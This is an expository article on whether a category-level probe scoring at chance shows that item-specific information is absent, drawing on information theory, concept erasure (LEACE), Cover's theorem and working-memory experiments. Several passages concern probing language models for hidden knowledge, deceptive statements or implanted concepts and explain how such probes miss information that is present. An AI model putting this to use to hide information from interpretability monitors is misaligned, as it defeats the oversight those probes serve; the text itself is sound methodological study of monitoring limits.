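# Do null results from category-level probes show that item-specific information is absent?

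## What probes, categories, items and null results are

A probe is a classifier trained to read some property from the internal activity of an artificial neural network or a brain. Neuroscientists use probes to study what information a brain region holds while a person looks at a picture or keeps it in mind. Machine-learning researchers use them to study what a language model has extracted from its input. Many probes sort activity into broad categories, such as faces and houses, nouns and verbs, or honest and deceptive statements. When such a probe does no better than guessing, the outcome is a null result. A researcher might conclude from it that the system also lacks information about the individual item, meaning the particular face, word or statement.

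The conclusion that information is absent can matter a lot. Memory researchers have taken failed decoding as a sign that an item is no longer held in ongoing brain activity, even though the person still remembers it. People who examine language models would like to use probes to rule out hidden knowledge, bad intentions or emotions.

### Activations and linear probes

An activation, written X, is the vector (an ordered list of numbers) that a researcher records from a network or a brain region at one moment. In a language model, these are the outputs of one layer at one word, typically several hundred to several thousand numbers. In a brain scanner, they are signal strengths from small blocks of tissue called voxels, and in electroencephalography (EEG), they are voltages at electrodes on the scalp. An activation with N numbers is a point in a space of N dimensions. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein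 (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, describe the classifier's job as finding a boundary in that space between one condition's points and the other's.

Probing came to language models from neuroscience, according to Millière's *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024). Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) dates the first such studies on language to 2015. Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the "linear classifier probe" as a tool for examining a network layer by layer.

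With two labels, say "animal" and "tool", the usual linear probe is logistic regression:

P(animal | X) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · X + b)))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in X. w · X multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and the constant b is then added to that sum. A large positive total gives a probability near 1, a large negative total gives one near 0, and a total of exactly 0 gives 0.5. The probe is called linear because the points where the total is 0 form a flat boundary.

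To train the probe, the researcher feeds it activations with known labels and computes a loss, the average of −log P(correct label). An algorithm then adjusts w and b in small steps to bring the loss down. The network or brain under study does not change. With more than two labels, each label k gets its own weights, and a function called softmax turns the totals into probabilities:

P(k | X) = exp(wₖ · X + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · X + bⱼ)

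A probe with thousands of weights can fit chance patterns in its training data, so researchers test it on activations it was not trained on. They usually do this by cross-validation. They split the data into, say, five parts, train a probe on four and test it on the fifth, repeat this until each part has been used for testing, and average the accuracies. Belinkov points out that the score depends on the choice of probe and the labelled examples, as well as on the network and the data it was trained on. Any of these can cause a low score.

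### Eight animals and eight tools

Suppose a researcher picks eight animals (horse, cow, dog, cat, owl, frog, bee, shark) and eight tools (hammer, saw, drill, wrench, chisel, pliers, file, axe). The researcher presents each one 20 times, using a different photograph each time for a person in a scanner or a different sentence each time for a language model, and records one activation per presentation, for a total of 320.

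Each of the sixteen things is an item, written I. "Animal" and "tool" are categories, written C, which are groups of items that share a label. The item determines the category here, since a horse is always an animal, but this isn't true in every design. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) treat single word forms as items and grammatical classes as categories, and they deliberately chose words like "walk" that occur as both nouns and verbs.

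A category-level probe uses the labels "animal" and "tool" and pools all the items within each category. An item-level probe uses a label for each item. The cleanest version works within one category, for example by identifying which animal each of the 160 animal activations represents. Item-specific information is whatever in the activation distinguishes a horse from a cow, or a saw from a drill.

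Testing for item-specific information within one category keeps category information from raising the score. A sixteen-way probe that used only the difference between animals and tools could pick the right category every time and guess among its eight members. It would score 12.5 percent, twice the 6.25 percent expected from guessing among all sixteen items.

Real experiments have used similar designs. Shinkareva, Mason and colleagues (2008), in *Using fMRI Brain Activation to Identify Cognitive States*, showed people line drawings of five tools and five dwellings, such as a hammer and a castle. From activity outside the visual areas, they could identify which of the ten drawings a person was viewing, and they could identify its category even more accurately. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports linear probes on language models that had each been given one of five hidden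 concepts through further training. The probes predicted very well which concept a model carried, but each concept also went with particular copies of the model, so the probes may have picked up traces of those copies. The category-level counterpart would be a probe for "this model is hiding something", with all five concepts pooled.

### Chance and null results

Chance is the accuracy expected from guessing without any information. It is 50 percent for "animal or tool" and 12.5 percent for "which of eight animals". If the item-level probe instead chooses between two of the eight animals at a time, chance is 50 percent again. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* used pairwise tests like this on individual object images and reached 80 percent in the early visual cortex of two participants. Chance also changes when the categories have unequal numbers of trials. If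 70 percent of the trials showed animals, a probe that always answered "animal" would be right 70 percent of the time.

A guesser's score also varies by chance. If each of the 320 trials serves once as a test trial and the trials are treated as independent, a guesser gets 176 or more right (55 percent) in slightly under one experiment in twenty. For the eight-way animal question, with 160 trials, the corresponding threshold is 28 right (17.5 percent). Lower scores would not pass the conventional 5 percent test.

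Trials in cross-validation are not fully independent, so many researchers estimate chance performance by shuffling the labels and rerunning the analysis. Houghton and colleagues did this when testing whether a probe could separate a word's noun uses from its verb uses after they subtracted the noun-verb difference shared by all the words. They balanced the two classes so that chance was 0.50. On their largest model from Pythia, a family of openly available language models, the probe averaged 0.50 with shuffled labels, with an interval from 0.48 to 0.53, and scored 0.94 with the true labels.

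A null result is a score that the researcher cannot distinguish from chance or another stated baseline. Chance is sometimes too low a baseline. Belinkov cites several studies in which probes extracted a good deal of information from networks with randomised weights. How strongly a null result counts as evidence depends largely on the experiment's power, which is the probability that it would detect a signal of a given strength if one existed.

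### New occurrences and held-out items

The researcher can train the animal-or-tool probe on 16 of the 20 presentations of each item and test it on the other four. Every test trial is then a new presentation of an item that was in the training data. For example, the probe is tested on the horse after training on 16 presentations of the horse labeled "animal". Or the researcher can leave the frog, the bee, the file and the axe out of training and test the probe on these held-out items.

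The choice changes what a good score means. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every English word one of 45 labels at random, kept that label each time the word occurred, and trained probes on activations from the language model ELMo. Because the labels were random, a probe could only learn them word by word. A linear probe still got 71.2 percent of them right, compared with 97.2 percent for real parts of speech. A probe with an extra nonlinear layer got 92.8 percent of the random labels right. Similarly, an animal-or-tool probe could do well on known items by learning sixteen separate facts, even if nothing in the activations marked animals as a group.

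Testing a probe on held-out items prevents it from succeeding by memorising. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, kept every word in the probe's training data out of the test data, so a probe that had only memorised words would have fallen to chance. To succeed on held-out items, a probe needs a shared code, which is a part of the activation common to all items in a category, such as frog, horse and cow. *Resolving the neural dynamics of visual and auditory scene processing* makes the same point about brain recordings. If a classifier learns to separate animate from inanimate things on one set of images and then succeeds on another set, this suggests that it has picked up animacy in general.

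Failure on held-out items is harder to interpret. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a probe fitted on sequences built with rules that were kept in further training and tested on sequences built with rules that were omitted from it. A high score required the network's representations of the omitted rules to be intact and to code the relevant symbol in the same way as those of the kept rules. A low score alone would not show which of these conditions had failed.

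An item-level probe cannot be tested on held-out items, because a probe trained without owls has no weights for "owl". It is always tested on new occurrences of the items it was trained on. Researchers therefore need to vary the photographs or sentences used in training, or the probe may learn to recognise only one particular picture of an owl.

### From a failed probe to a claim of absence

Say the animal-or-tool probe scores 51 percent. Writers often confuse three claims about this result. "The probe found nothing" means that this classifier, trained on these trials, did not beat chance. "The information is not in the activation" means that no classifier trained on the activation X could succeed. "The system does not represent or use the information" is about the whole brain or network, including the parts that nobody recorded. Representing a feature also requires more than carrying information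 about it. On the philosophical account that Millière adopts, a pattern of activity represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, the system uses that information in its task, and the pattern can sometimes misrepresent the feature.

Some researchers have treated low probe accuracy as evidence that a network does not represent the information being probed. Belinkov quotes an influential 2018 paper on recurrent networks as saying that "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". A 2017 paper on sentence vectors drew the same inference, then weakened it in parentheses to the claim that the property was not encoded in a useful way. A recent survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), lists concluding that a property is not encoded because probe accuracy is low among the inappropriate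 uses of probing. Ritchie and colleagues reject the same inference for brains: the experimenter may have picked the wrong classifier or the wrong stimuli, or the brain's code may not suit a linear readout. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives a similar warning for language models, citing nonlinear probes that recovered sentence structure more accurately than linear ones.

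*Decoding Images in the Mind's Eye* (Shatek, Grootswagers and colleagues, 2019) reports an EEG experiment on mental imagery that used two pictures of Santa Claus and two of the Sydney Harbour Bridge. Sixteen people saw all four in sequence, and a cue then told them which one to imagine. The researchers trained one classifier to separate Santas from bridges and others to separate the two pictures within each pair. All of the classifiers worked within about a tenth of a second of a picture appearing, but none worked while people were imagining one. Yet afterwards the participants picked out the right picture 92 percent of the time, even with mirror images among the options. They clearly had and used information that the probes did not detect. The experiment does not show whether the EEG recordings contained that information during the imagining, since a person can remember which picture to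 choose without holding a vivid image of it.

A probe's success also does not show that the model uses the decoded information. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that removing the parts of a language model that fed only the probe made the probe's score collapse but left the model's behaviour largely unchanged. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct answer with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times chance, on trials where the model had answered wrongly.

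The disputed inference is that if a category-level probe gives a null result, the activation contains no item-specific information. This inference goes from "not found" to "not there", and from the category to the items in it. A probe that scores 51 percent on "animal or tool" was never trained to tell a horse from a cow. The step from category to items is still plausible, because the item determines the category. Anyone who could work out from the activation that the item was a horse would also know that it was an animal, so it seems that information about items should have shown up in the category score.

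## How item information can be present while a category probe reads chance

Information theory offers an exact way to check whether a lack of category information implies a lack of item information. It measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. A choice among sixteen equally likely items involves log₂ 16 = 4 bits of uncertainty, and a choice between two equally likely categories involves 1 bit. The mutual information between an activation and a label is the average number of bits by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label. It is zero only when the two are statistically independent, so that the activation is no help in guessing the label.

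### Splitting item information in two

The usual symbol for mutual information is I, so in I(X; I) the letter outside the brackets means information and the letter inside means the item. There are two ways to add up what an activation reveals about the item and the category together. One can start with the category and then add what the activation reveals about the item once the category is known:

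I(X; I, C) = I(X; C) + I(X; I | C)

Or one can start with the item:

I(X; I, C) = I(X; I) + I(X; C | I)

The last term, I(X; C | I), is what the activation adds about the category for someone who already knows the item. It must be zero, because the item fixes the category and there is nothing left to learn. Setting the two totals equal gives the chain rule:

I(X; I) = I(X; C) + I(X; I | C)

The total information about the item is the sum of category information, I(X; C), and item-specific information, I(X; I | C). With eight animals and eight tools, an activation that identified the item perfectly would carry 4 bits, one distinguishing animals from tools and three identifying the item among the eight in its category.

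A category-level probe tests only for I(X; C), the information that activations carry about category. Researchers train and test it on pairs of activations and category labels. If two systems produce the same pairs equally often, any category probe will do equally well on both, even if one system holds three bits of item-specific information and the other holds none.

### A feature that cuts across the categories

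Suppose there are four equally likely items, A1 and A2 in category A and B1 and B2 in category B. The activation has only two possible states, p when the item is A1 or B1 and q when it is A2 or B2.

Observing p rules out A2 and B2, which halves the possibilities, so the activation carries one bit about the item. But A and B are still equally likely, so it carries no information about the category. In chain rule terms, I(X; C) = 0 and I(X; I | C) = 1 bit. An item probe within category A is always right, because A1 always produces p and A2 always produces q. The category probe is right half the time, and neither a more complex probe nor more data would improve it.

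In another system, a coin toss sets the state to p or q regardless of the item, so the activations carry no information about the item. Yet in both systems the four pairs (p, A), (q, A), (p, B) and (q, B) each make up a quarter of the data, so no one could tell the systems apart from the states and category labels alone.

Many features vary among items but are equally common in each category. For example, a brain region might respond to colour, and half of the animals and half of the tools in the photographs might be brown. Experimenters often create this situation deliberately by matching categories for size, brightness or word frequency, so that a probe cannot succeed by detecting one of these instead of the category. A well-matched feature can still distinguish items, but it can no longer help the category probe.

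An activation can carry most of the information about an item while a category probe reads chance. Suppose the sixteen items produce eight different activations, each shared by one animal and one tool. The horse and the hammer produce one activation, the cow and the saw another, and so on. The activation then carries three of the four bits needed to identify the item. A probe that chooses among the eight animals scores 100 percent, against 12.5 percent for guessing, while the animal-or-tool probe stays at 50 percent.

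### Categories with the same average activation

In that example the category information really was missing. A probe can also score at chance because it is the wrong kind of probe. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a quantity that takes the kind of probe into account. Choose a family V of probes, such as all linear ones. Let H_V(C) be the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach without using the activation. Let H_V(C | X) be the lowest average loss with the activation. The usable information is the difference:

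I_V(X → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C | X)

Usable information is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require every family to include probes that ignore the activation. If the family V contains every possible function, the usable information equals the mutual information. With a smaller family, it can be far lower. Their example is an encrypted message, which carries as much mutual information about its subject as the plain text does but is almost useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. Decryption raises the usable information, although no processing can raise the mutual information.

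The loss of a well-trained linear probe estimates H_V(C | X) for linear probes. A null result is therefore evidence that the *linearly usable* category information is close to zero, which is a much weaker claim than I(X; C) = 0. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* makes a similar distinction, noting that a more expressive probe may better estimate whether information is present at all, while a linear probe tests whether it is linearly decodable.

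For example, the four items could lie on a plane, with A1 at u = (1, 0), A2 at −u = (−1, 0), B1 at v = (0, 1) and B2 at −v = (0, −1). They form a diamond with the A items at the left and right corners and the B items at the top and bottom. Each item has a different activation, so the activation completely identifies the item. However, the average activation is (0, 0) for both categories.

*LEACE* (2023), a paper about erasing concepts from activations, proves that activations "linearly guard" a label exactly when every class has the same mean activation. Activations linearly guard a label when no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, which gives the same answer every time. The theorem covers linear predictors of the form b + WX, where X is the activation and W is a table of weights, scored with any convex loss. A loss is convex if the loss at the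 average of two predictions is never greater than the average of their two losses, as is true of the loss used to train logistic regression.

If every category has the same mean activation, no linear predictor can get a lower average loss than the best constant predictor, provided the loss is convex. Convexity implies that a linear predictor's average loss on a category is at least as high as it would be if every activation in that category were replaced by the category's mean. When the means are equal, this replacement gives the predictor the same input every time, so it can only give a constant answer. Conversely, if the means differ, a small change to the best constant predictor's weights will lower its logistic loss.

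In the diamond, a probe that outputs 0.5 for every item has an average loss of ln 2, or about 0.693. With weights (1, 0) and b = 0, the probe leans towards A on the right. Its loss falls to 0.313 on A1, rises to 1.313 on A2 and stays at 0.693 on the B items, so the average rises to 0.753. No other weights bring the average below 0.693, so training brings the weights to zero and the probe outputs 0.5 everywhere.

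A line drawn by hand, with the rule "A if the first number is above 0.5", classifies A1, B1 and B2 correctly and gets only A2 wrong. Logistic regression does not settle on this line because it minimises loss, not the number of errors. A logistic probe with weights (10, 0) and b = −5 has exactly this boundary, but it assigns A2 to B with near certainty, which raises its average loss to about 3.76. In a real sample with some noise, the trained weights will be slightly off zero. Accuracy could then be well above or below 50 percent by luck, even though the probabilities all stay near 0.5, so loss is the safer score here.

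A four-way item probe, by contrast, can identify the item. If its weights for the four items are 10u, −10u, 10v and −10v, the correct item gets a total of 10, two others get 0 and the opposite one gets −10. Softmax then gives the correct item a probability above 0.9999.

In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) analysed a similar arrangement, with one cluster of activations in each quadrant of the plane. They assumed that the category was hidden from linear probes and proved that a four-way softmax probe could still recover it completely, because the quadrant determines the category. Each of the probe's four scores is a linear function of the activation, but picking the largest is a nonlinear step, and that step is enough to recover the category. A probe with only two output labels can't do this, at least for the simplified family of two-way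 classifiers they studied. A probe that can square its inputs also works for the diamond, because the first number squared minus the second number squared is 1 for both A items and −1 for both B items. Researchers found a real case in Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, where the choice of labels determined whether a linear probe worked.

Researchers can also make class means equal on purpose. The erasure method LEACE does this with the smallest possible change to the activations. *LEACE*, the paper named after the method, reports a test on short biographies processed by the language model BERT. After the researchers erased gender, logistic probes could predict it only at chance, but another probe could still predict the person's profession with 77.3 percent accuracy, down from 79.3 percent. When they erased eighteen part-of-speech tags, the activations lost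 only 17 of their several hundred dimensions. A probe for these tags would then be at chance, even though words could still differ along nearly all of the original dimensions.

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) warn against drawing strong conclusions from such a null result. On the data used to fit LEACE, a fully trained logistic probe must output a constant, so its failure is not evidence of anything else. They used LEACE on chest X-rays to hide whether a patient had a chest tube, which often goes with a diagnosis of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. After erasure, a probe for tubes that pooled all the patients did worse than a guess based on the diagnosis alone. But tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, because LEACE had equalised the means for patients with and without tubes overall, but not within each diagnosis.

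### Items with unrelated codes

A shared code may also be missing altogether. Suppose each item has its own arbitrary activation, so that "horse" is no more similar to "cow" than to "hammer". With 250 animals and 250 tools in a network layer with 4,096 numbers, some flat boundary can always separate all the animals from all the tools. The same is true for any other way of dividing the 500 items into two groups.

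This follows from a theorem usually credited to a 1965 paper by Thomas Cover. An earlier version is in a report by Cover (1964), *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*. There are 2^M ways to sort M points into two labelled groups. The number of these that a flat boundary through the origin can achieve in N dimensions is

L(M, N) = 2 × Σ (M − 1 choose i), summed over i from 0 to N − 1

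The formula requires the points to be in general position, which means no set of N or fewer is linearly dependent. Random points satisfy this condition almost surely.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding the points one at a time. If a flat boundary can sort the first M points in a given way while passing through the new point, a tiny shift will put that point on either side, so the old sorting produces two new ones. Otherwise, the new point can go on only one side, and the old sorting produces one. Forcing a boundary through a given point removes one dimension of freedom, so L(M, N − 1) of the old sortings count twice. This gives L(M + 1, N) = L(M, N) + L(M, N − 1), and applying that equation repeatedly gives the formula.

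When there are no more points than dimensions, the sum includes every possible term, so L(M, N) equals 2^M and every sorting is achievable. With 500 items in 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe could therefore learn "animal or tool", "first letter before N", or labels assigned by coin toss. With 8,192 items, twice the number of dimensions, half of all possible sortings would still be achievable. The diamond has too few dimensions for every sorting to be achievable. A probe's constant b acts as one extra dimension, so the formula treats its four points in a plane as having three dimensions and gives 14 of the 16 sortings. The two that no line can achieve are A against B and the same sorting with the labels swapped.

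The 500-item probe's score depends entirely on how the researcher splits the data. If the test uses new occurrences of the trained items and the noise is low, the probe will score close to 100 percent. If it uses held-out items, the expected score is 50 percent, because a held-out item's activation is unrelated to its category. Cover called a new point ambiguous if two boundaries fit the training points perfectly but put the new point on opposite sides. With 500 training items in 4,096 dimensions, every new item is ambiguous. By Cover's formula, about half of new items would still be ambiguous if the labels were random and there were three training items per dimension, or more than 12,000 in total. Cover stressed that this calculation leaves out any tendency of patterns to cluster by category, which a shared code would produce.

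A split that mixes the two kinds of test produces a score in between. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) calculates how well a pure memoriser would do if it gave every word not seen in training the most frequent label. Its error rate is the share of test words that are new multiplied by the error rate of always guessing that label. In a balanced two-category experiment where a quarter of the test trials show new items, the memoriser would get 0.25 × 0.5 = 12.5 percent wrong and score 87.5 percent. A researcher could easily mistake that score for evidence of a shared code with a few difficult items.

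Networks with random weights can produce good scores too. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) found that a linear probe could recover two underlying coordinates almost perfectly from a random network about 100 units wide. They therefore recommend testing a probe under changed conditions, for example by training it on pictures in one visual style and testing it on another. But they add that this test is also designed for linear codes. A network that encoded a property faithfully along a curved surface could also do badly on it.

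When items have unrelated codes, a null result on held-out items correctly indicates that the category has no shared code. The activation still identifies the items, and a 500-way item probe tested on new occurrences of the same items could classify nearly all of them correctly.

### A weak shared code

Lastly, a shared code that a linear probe could read may exist but be too weak to detect with the available data. Suppose one direction in the activation marks the category and another marks the item within it. Noise in every direction has a standard deviation of 1. The two categories are 0.2 apart along the category direction, and the two items in each category are 2 apart along the item direction.

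For two equally likely groups separated by s noise units, the best possible accuracy is Φ(s/2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The categories are 0.2 noise units apart, so the category probe can reach at most Φ(0.1), or 54 percent. The items within a category are 2 units apart, so the item probe can reach Φ(1), or 84 percent. The activation carries roughly 0.007 bits of information about the category and 0.49 bits about the item within the category.

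A category probe with a true accuracy of 54 percent would get the required 176 of 320 answers correct in only about 38 percent of experiments, so most experiments would miss a real effect. The item probe would almost always pass its own test, even though it has only the 160 trials from one category.

These figures apply only if the researcher already knows which directions to use. In practice, the researcher has to estimate them from training data, and each additional noisy dimension makes that harder. Suppose the activation has 1,000 dimensions, only two of which carry any signal, and the researcher uses a simple probe whose weights are the difference between the two groups' average training activations. Expected accuracy falls to roughly 50.2 percent for the category probe, with 256 training trials, and 63 percent for the item probe, with 128. The category probe would now pass its test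 in about one experiment in twenty, hardly more often than by guessing, while the item probe would still pass in more than nine out of ten.

Pooling can weaken a category signal further if only some of the items carry it. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, studied a closely related problem in probes for social bias. They measured performance with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen example of one group gets a higher score than a randomly chosen example of the other, so chance is 0.5. In their mathematical model, a fraction α of the texts contains a demographic marker such as "he" or "she", and the rest carry no information about the label. The best possible AUC is

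α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

The AUC is close to 1 if every text has a marker and the groups are far apart. If only 30 percent of the texts have one, the AUC cannot exceed 0.755, however far apart the marked texts are. Hai and Li tested six language models and found AUCs of about 1.0 when every text contained a marker and 0.55 to 0.75 in more realistic mixtures. The same formula would apply if only 30 percent of the animals and 30 percent of the tools carried a shared code and the others lay midway between the groups.

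Hai and Li also calculated the smallest fraction of marked texts that a test could reliably detect. For a sample of 100 texts and a separation of 8 noise units, which is at the low end of what they measured, that fraction is about 6 percent, assuming a 5 percent false-alarm rate and 80 percent power. Below that, the test would often return a null result even if the signal in the marked texts were very strong. They recommend calling such an audit "underpowered" rather than calling the model "unbiased".

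### If the item is known, so is the category

The item determines the category, which raises an obvious objection to these examples: how could the category be undetectable if the item is not?

The objection is right about what information is present. An item probe can be turned into a category probe by adding a list of which items are animals and which are tools, and the combined probe is right whenever the item probe is. The chain rule also implies that an activation that completely identifies the item carries all the category information and all the item-specific information. The amounts in the four examples are as follows, ignoring noise in all but the last.

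| Arrangement | Category information I(X; C) | Item-specific information I(X; I \| C) | Category probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature that cuts across the categories (4 items) | 0 bits | 1 bit | 50% for any probe |
| Equal category means (4 items) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 50% expected for a probe that outputs 0.5 and guesses |
| Unrelated item codes (500 items) | 1 bit | 7.97 bits | 50% expected on held-out items |
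| Weak shared code (4 items) | 0.007 bits | 0.49 bits | 54% at best |

With equal means or unrelated codes, the activation carries the full bit about the category. A linear probe fails when the means are equal because it cannot group two opposite corners of the diamond together. With unrelated codes, the train/test split causes the failure, since the probe is tested on items whose codes it had no chance to learn. In both cases, an item probe combined with a list of each item's category would recover the category perfectly for known items.

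The objection does not apply to the feature that cuts across the categories, because there the activation only narrows four possible items to two, which belong to different categories. With the weak code, the activation also identifies the item only partly, and it mostly carries information about which member of the category is present.

If no readout of any kind could classify items as animals or tools with better than 50 percent accuracy, then no readout could name the item among all sixteen with better than 50 percent accuracy, because naming the item correctly also gives its category. That limit is still far above the 6.25 percent expected from guessing among sixteen items. The eight activations that were each shared by one animal and one tool reach the limit exactly. Each leaves two candidates, so a guess between them is right half the time. The activation could therefore still hold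 three of the four bits needed to identify the item. To conclude that item accuracy cannot exceed 50 percent, a researcher would have to rule out every possible category readout, and one failed linear probe rules out very little.

*Conditional probing* (2021) points out that if the family of probes contains all functions, two representations are equally useful whenever a bijection links them. A bijection is a reversible recoding that gives each activation its own unique replacement, so a securely encrypted activation would count as just as informative as the original. Researchers who want to know what another part of the network could easily use therefore have good reason to restrict their probes. But a null result from a restricted probe is evidence about the format of the information, and doesn't settle whether the information is present.

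### Distinctions that a readout removes

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a more general result that covers all of these readouts. It concerns a probe p that reads a system's internal representation φ(s) of an input s. If the probe gives different outputs for two inputs, their representations must differ, because identical representations would have produced the same output. But if p(φ(s₁)) = p(φ(s₂)), the representations may be identical, or the probe may have mapped two different ones to the same output. A probe can therefore show that a system makes a distinction, but it can rule one out only if it preserves all the information in the representation.

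A category-level probe discards most of the information in an activation by design. A linear probe for two categories reduces an activation of 4,096 numbers to a single score, w · X + b. Unless all the weights are zero, the activation can change in 4,095 independent directions without affecting that score. If the activations for "horse" and "cow" differ only in those directions, the probe gives the same output for both. Training pushes the probe towards this result because "horse" and "cow" have the same label, so a difference between their outputs doesn't help with the task. Even a perfect animal-or-tool probe would answer "animal" for both, which is not evidence that the system cannot tell a horse from a cow.

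## The memory experiments that raised the objection

Memory researchers ran into this problem while testing an old assumption about short-term memory, the ability to hold information for a few seconds after it has disappeared from view. Since at least the 1940s, most had assumed that the brain stores such information by keeping the neurons that represent it active. Lewis-Peacock, Drysdale and colleagues pointed out in *Neural Evidence for a Distinction between Short-term Memory and the Focus of Attention* (2012) that nearly all the experiments behind this view had not separated memory from attention. Participants remembered things they would need next, so they were probably attending to them the whole time. The sustained activity could have been a sign of attention, with storage depending on something else.

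To separate the two, researchers need people to remember one thing while attending to another. Lewis-Peacock and colleagues first tried distraction. Thirteen participants learned pairs of pictures, such as a particular face with a particular place. In the scanner, they saw one picture, waited eleven seconds, and judged whether the next picture was its partner. On half of the trials, four irrelevant pictures flashed up during the wait. Before these distractors appeared, a category-level probe for faces, places and objects detected the category that participants were holding in mind. Afterward, it mainly detected the category of the distractors. Yet participants answered correctly 97 percent of the time with distractors and 96 percent without them.

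The researchers acknowledged two weaknesses in this result. The probe might have been able to detect only one category at a time, and a picture on a screen evokes a stronger brain response than one held in memory. They therefore ran a second experiment in which both items were already in memory when attention shifted.

### Two items and two cues

Each trial of the second experiment began with two items from different categories. The categories were English words, pronounceable nonwords and pairs of tilted line segments, so a participant might see the word "happy" and a pair of lines. Ten seconds later, arrows pointed to where one of the items had been, to indicate that the first test would be about that item. The test came eight seconds after this cue. A second cue then indicated the item for a second test, which was the same item on half of the trials ("repeat" trials) and the other item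 on the other half ("switch" trials).

After the first cue, the participant had good reason to concentrate on the cued item (the attended item) but still had to remember the other (the unattended item). The critical period is the delay between the first cue and the first test, when both items had to be stored but only one needed attention.

For words, participants judged whether the test stimulus was a synonym; for nonwords, whether it rhymed; and for lines, whether it had the same orientation. The researchers chose these tests to encourage participants to store words by meaning, nonwords by sound and lines by appearance, which should make the three categories as easy as possible for a probe to tell apart.

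The probe was a category-level logistic regression on about 11,000 voxels. Its training data came from a simpler task in which nine participants remembered one item at a time, with 24 trials for each category. The data covered the last six seconds of the delay, when nothing was on the screen, and the rest periods between trials, which had their own label.

The researchers then applied the trained probe to every two-second scan of the two-item task. For each category, it produced a number called classifier evidence. LaRocque, Lewis-Peacock and Postle (2014) describe this number in *Multiple neural states of representation in short-term memory?* as an estimate of how closely the new activation matches that category's pattern in the training data. The baseline was the evidence for the category missing from the trial, such as nonwords when a participant was remembering a word and a pair of lines.

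Before the first cue, evidence for both remembered categories was well above this baseline, so the probe could detect two categories at once. After the cue, evidence for the attended item's category stayed high, while evidence for the unattended item's category fell to a level indistinguishable from baseline. On switch trials, the second cue selected the previously unattended item, and evidence for its category rose again while evidence for the other category fell. Participants had clearly still remembered the unattended item, since they answered 88 percent of the tests correctly on switch trials, compared with 93 percent on repeat trials.

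Lewis-Peacock and colleagues concluded that short-term storage may not need sustained activity. An unattended item might survive as a temporary change in the strength of connections between neurons, and a cue could restore the original activity from that change. A brain scanner would not detect such a change while the neurons were quiet.

They also considered two other explanations. The brain might have recoded the unattended item into a different pattern of activity, or item-specific activity might have survived while the category-level pattern disappeared. They thought both unlikely, because no theory they knew of predicted that an attentional cue would immediately remove category information from a memory. They tested for recoding by training a new probe on activations from the critical delay, labelled with the category of the unattended item. The new probe also failed, but because its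 labels were still categories, this second null result was not evidence about whether item-specific activity had survived.

### The same task with EEG

Functional brain scanning measures changes in blood oxygen, so it could miss information carried by rhythmic electrical activity. LaRocque, Lewis-Peacock and colleagues (2013) therefore repeated the experiment with EEG in *Decoding Attended Information in Short-term Memory*. They recorded from eighteen participants and gave the probe 6,290 numbers for each moment, representing the signal's strength at 34 frequencies on each of 185 channels.

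In the one-item task, the probes chose the right category 45.3 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. They were right on 55.0 percent of line trials but only 40.4 percent of word trials and the same share of nonword trials, because they could hardly tell words from nonwords. The researchers dropped two participants whose probes scored below chance and applied the other sixteen probes to the two-item task.

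The pattern was the same as before. Evidence for both remembered categories was above baseline until the first cue. Afterwards, evidence for the attended category stayed above baseline (p < 0.005), but evidence for the unattended category did not differ reliably from it. On switch trials, evidence for the unattended category returned after the second cue (p = 0.002). In the EEG data, the unattended category's difference from baseline was no longer significant about 1.25 seconds after the first cue, but this time is approximate because the researchers had to smooth the data over 2.5-second windows.

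A probe trained while people attended to a single item might miss an unattended item held in a different pattern. LaRocque and colleagues addressed this by training new probes on the two-item task. They used only the line category, which the first probe had classified best, and tested whether the new probes could distinguish trials with lines from trials without them. They could when the lines were attended (p = 0.002), but not when the lines were unattended (p = 0.4).

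The EEG evidence for a complete fall to baseline is weaker than this summary might suggest. In the main analysis, the p-value for the unattended category during the critical delay was 0.25 on repeat trials and 0.09 on switch trials, even though the two trial types were identical until the second cue. A separate analysis of unattended lines that participants later remembered correctly also gave p = 0.09. The probe was right less than half the time even for a single attended item, so it could easily have missed a faint remaining signal.

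Not every category-level study got a null result. The 2014 review describes a visual search experiment by Peters and colleagues in which participants remembered two pictures, a cue selected one to search for first, and the other became the target later. Peters and colleagues could decode the category of the waiting picture in 17 clusters of voxels. LaRocque and colleagues replied that the waiting picture in that experiment always became relevant later, whereas in their own task this happened only half the time. In the visual search experiment, the waiting picture also appeared among the search images on half of the trials, so participants may have been actively suppressing it. These differences could explain the disagreement, but no experiment had yet tested whether they did.

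### What a category signal consists of

The 2014 review also argued that category decoding and item decoding should both detect an actively represented item. The activity for a remembered word should differ from the activity for other words and from the activity for lines. If either difference were missing, it would be hard to claim that the brain was actively representing the word.

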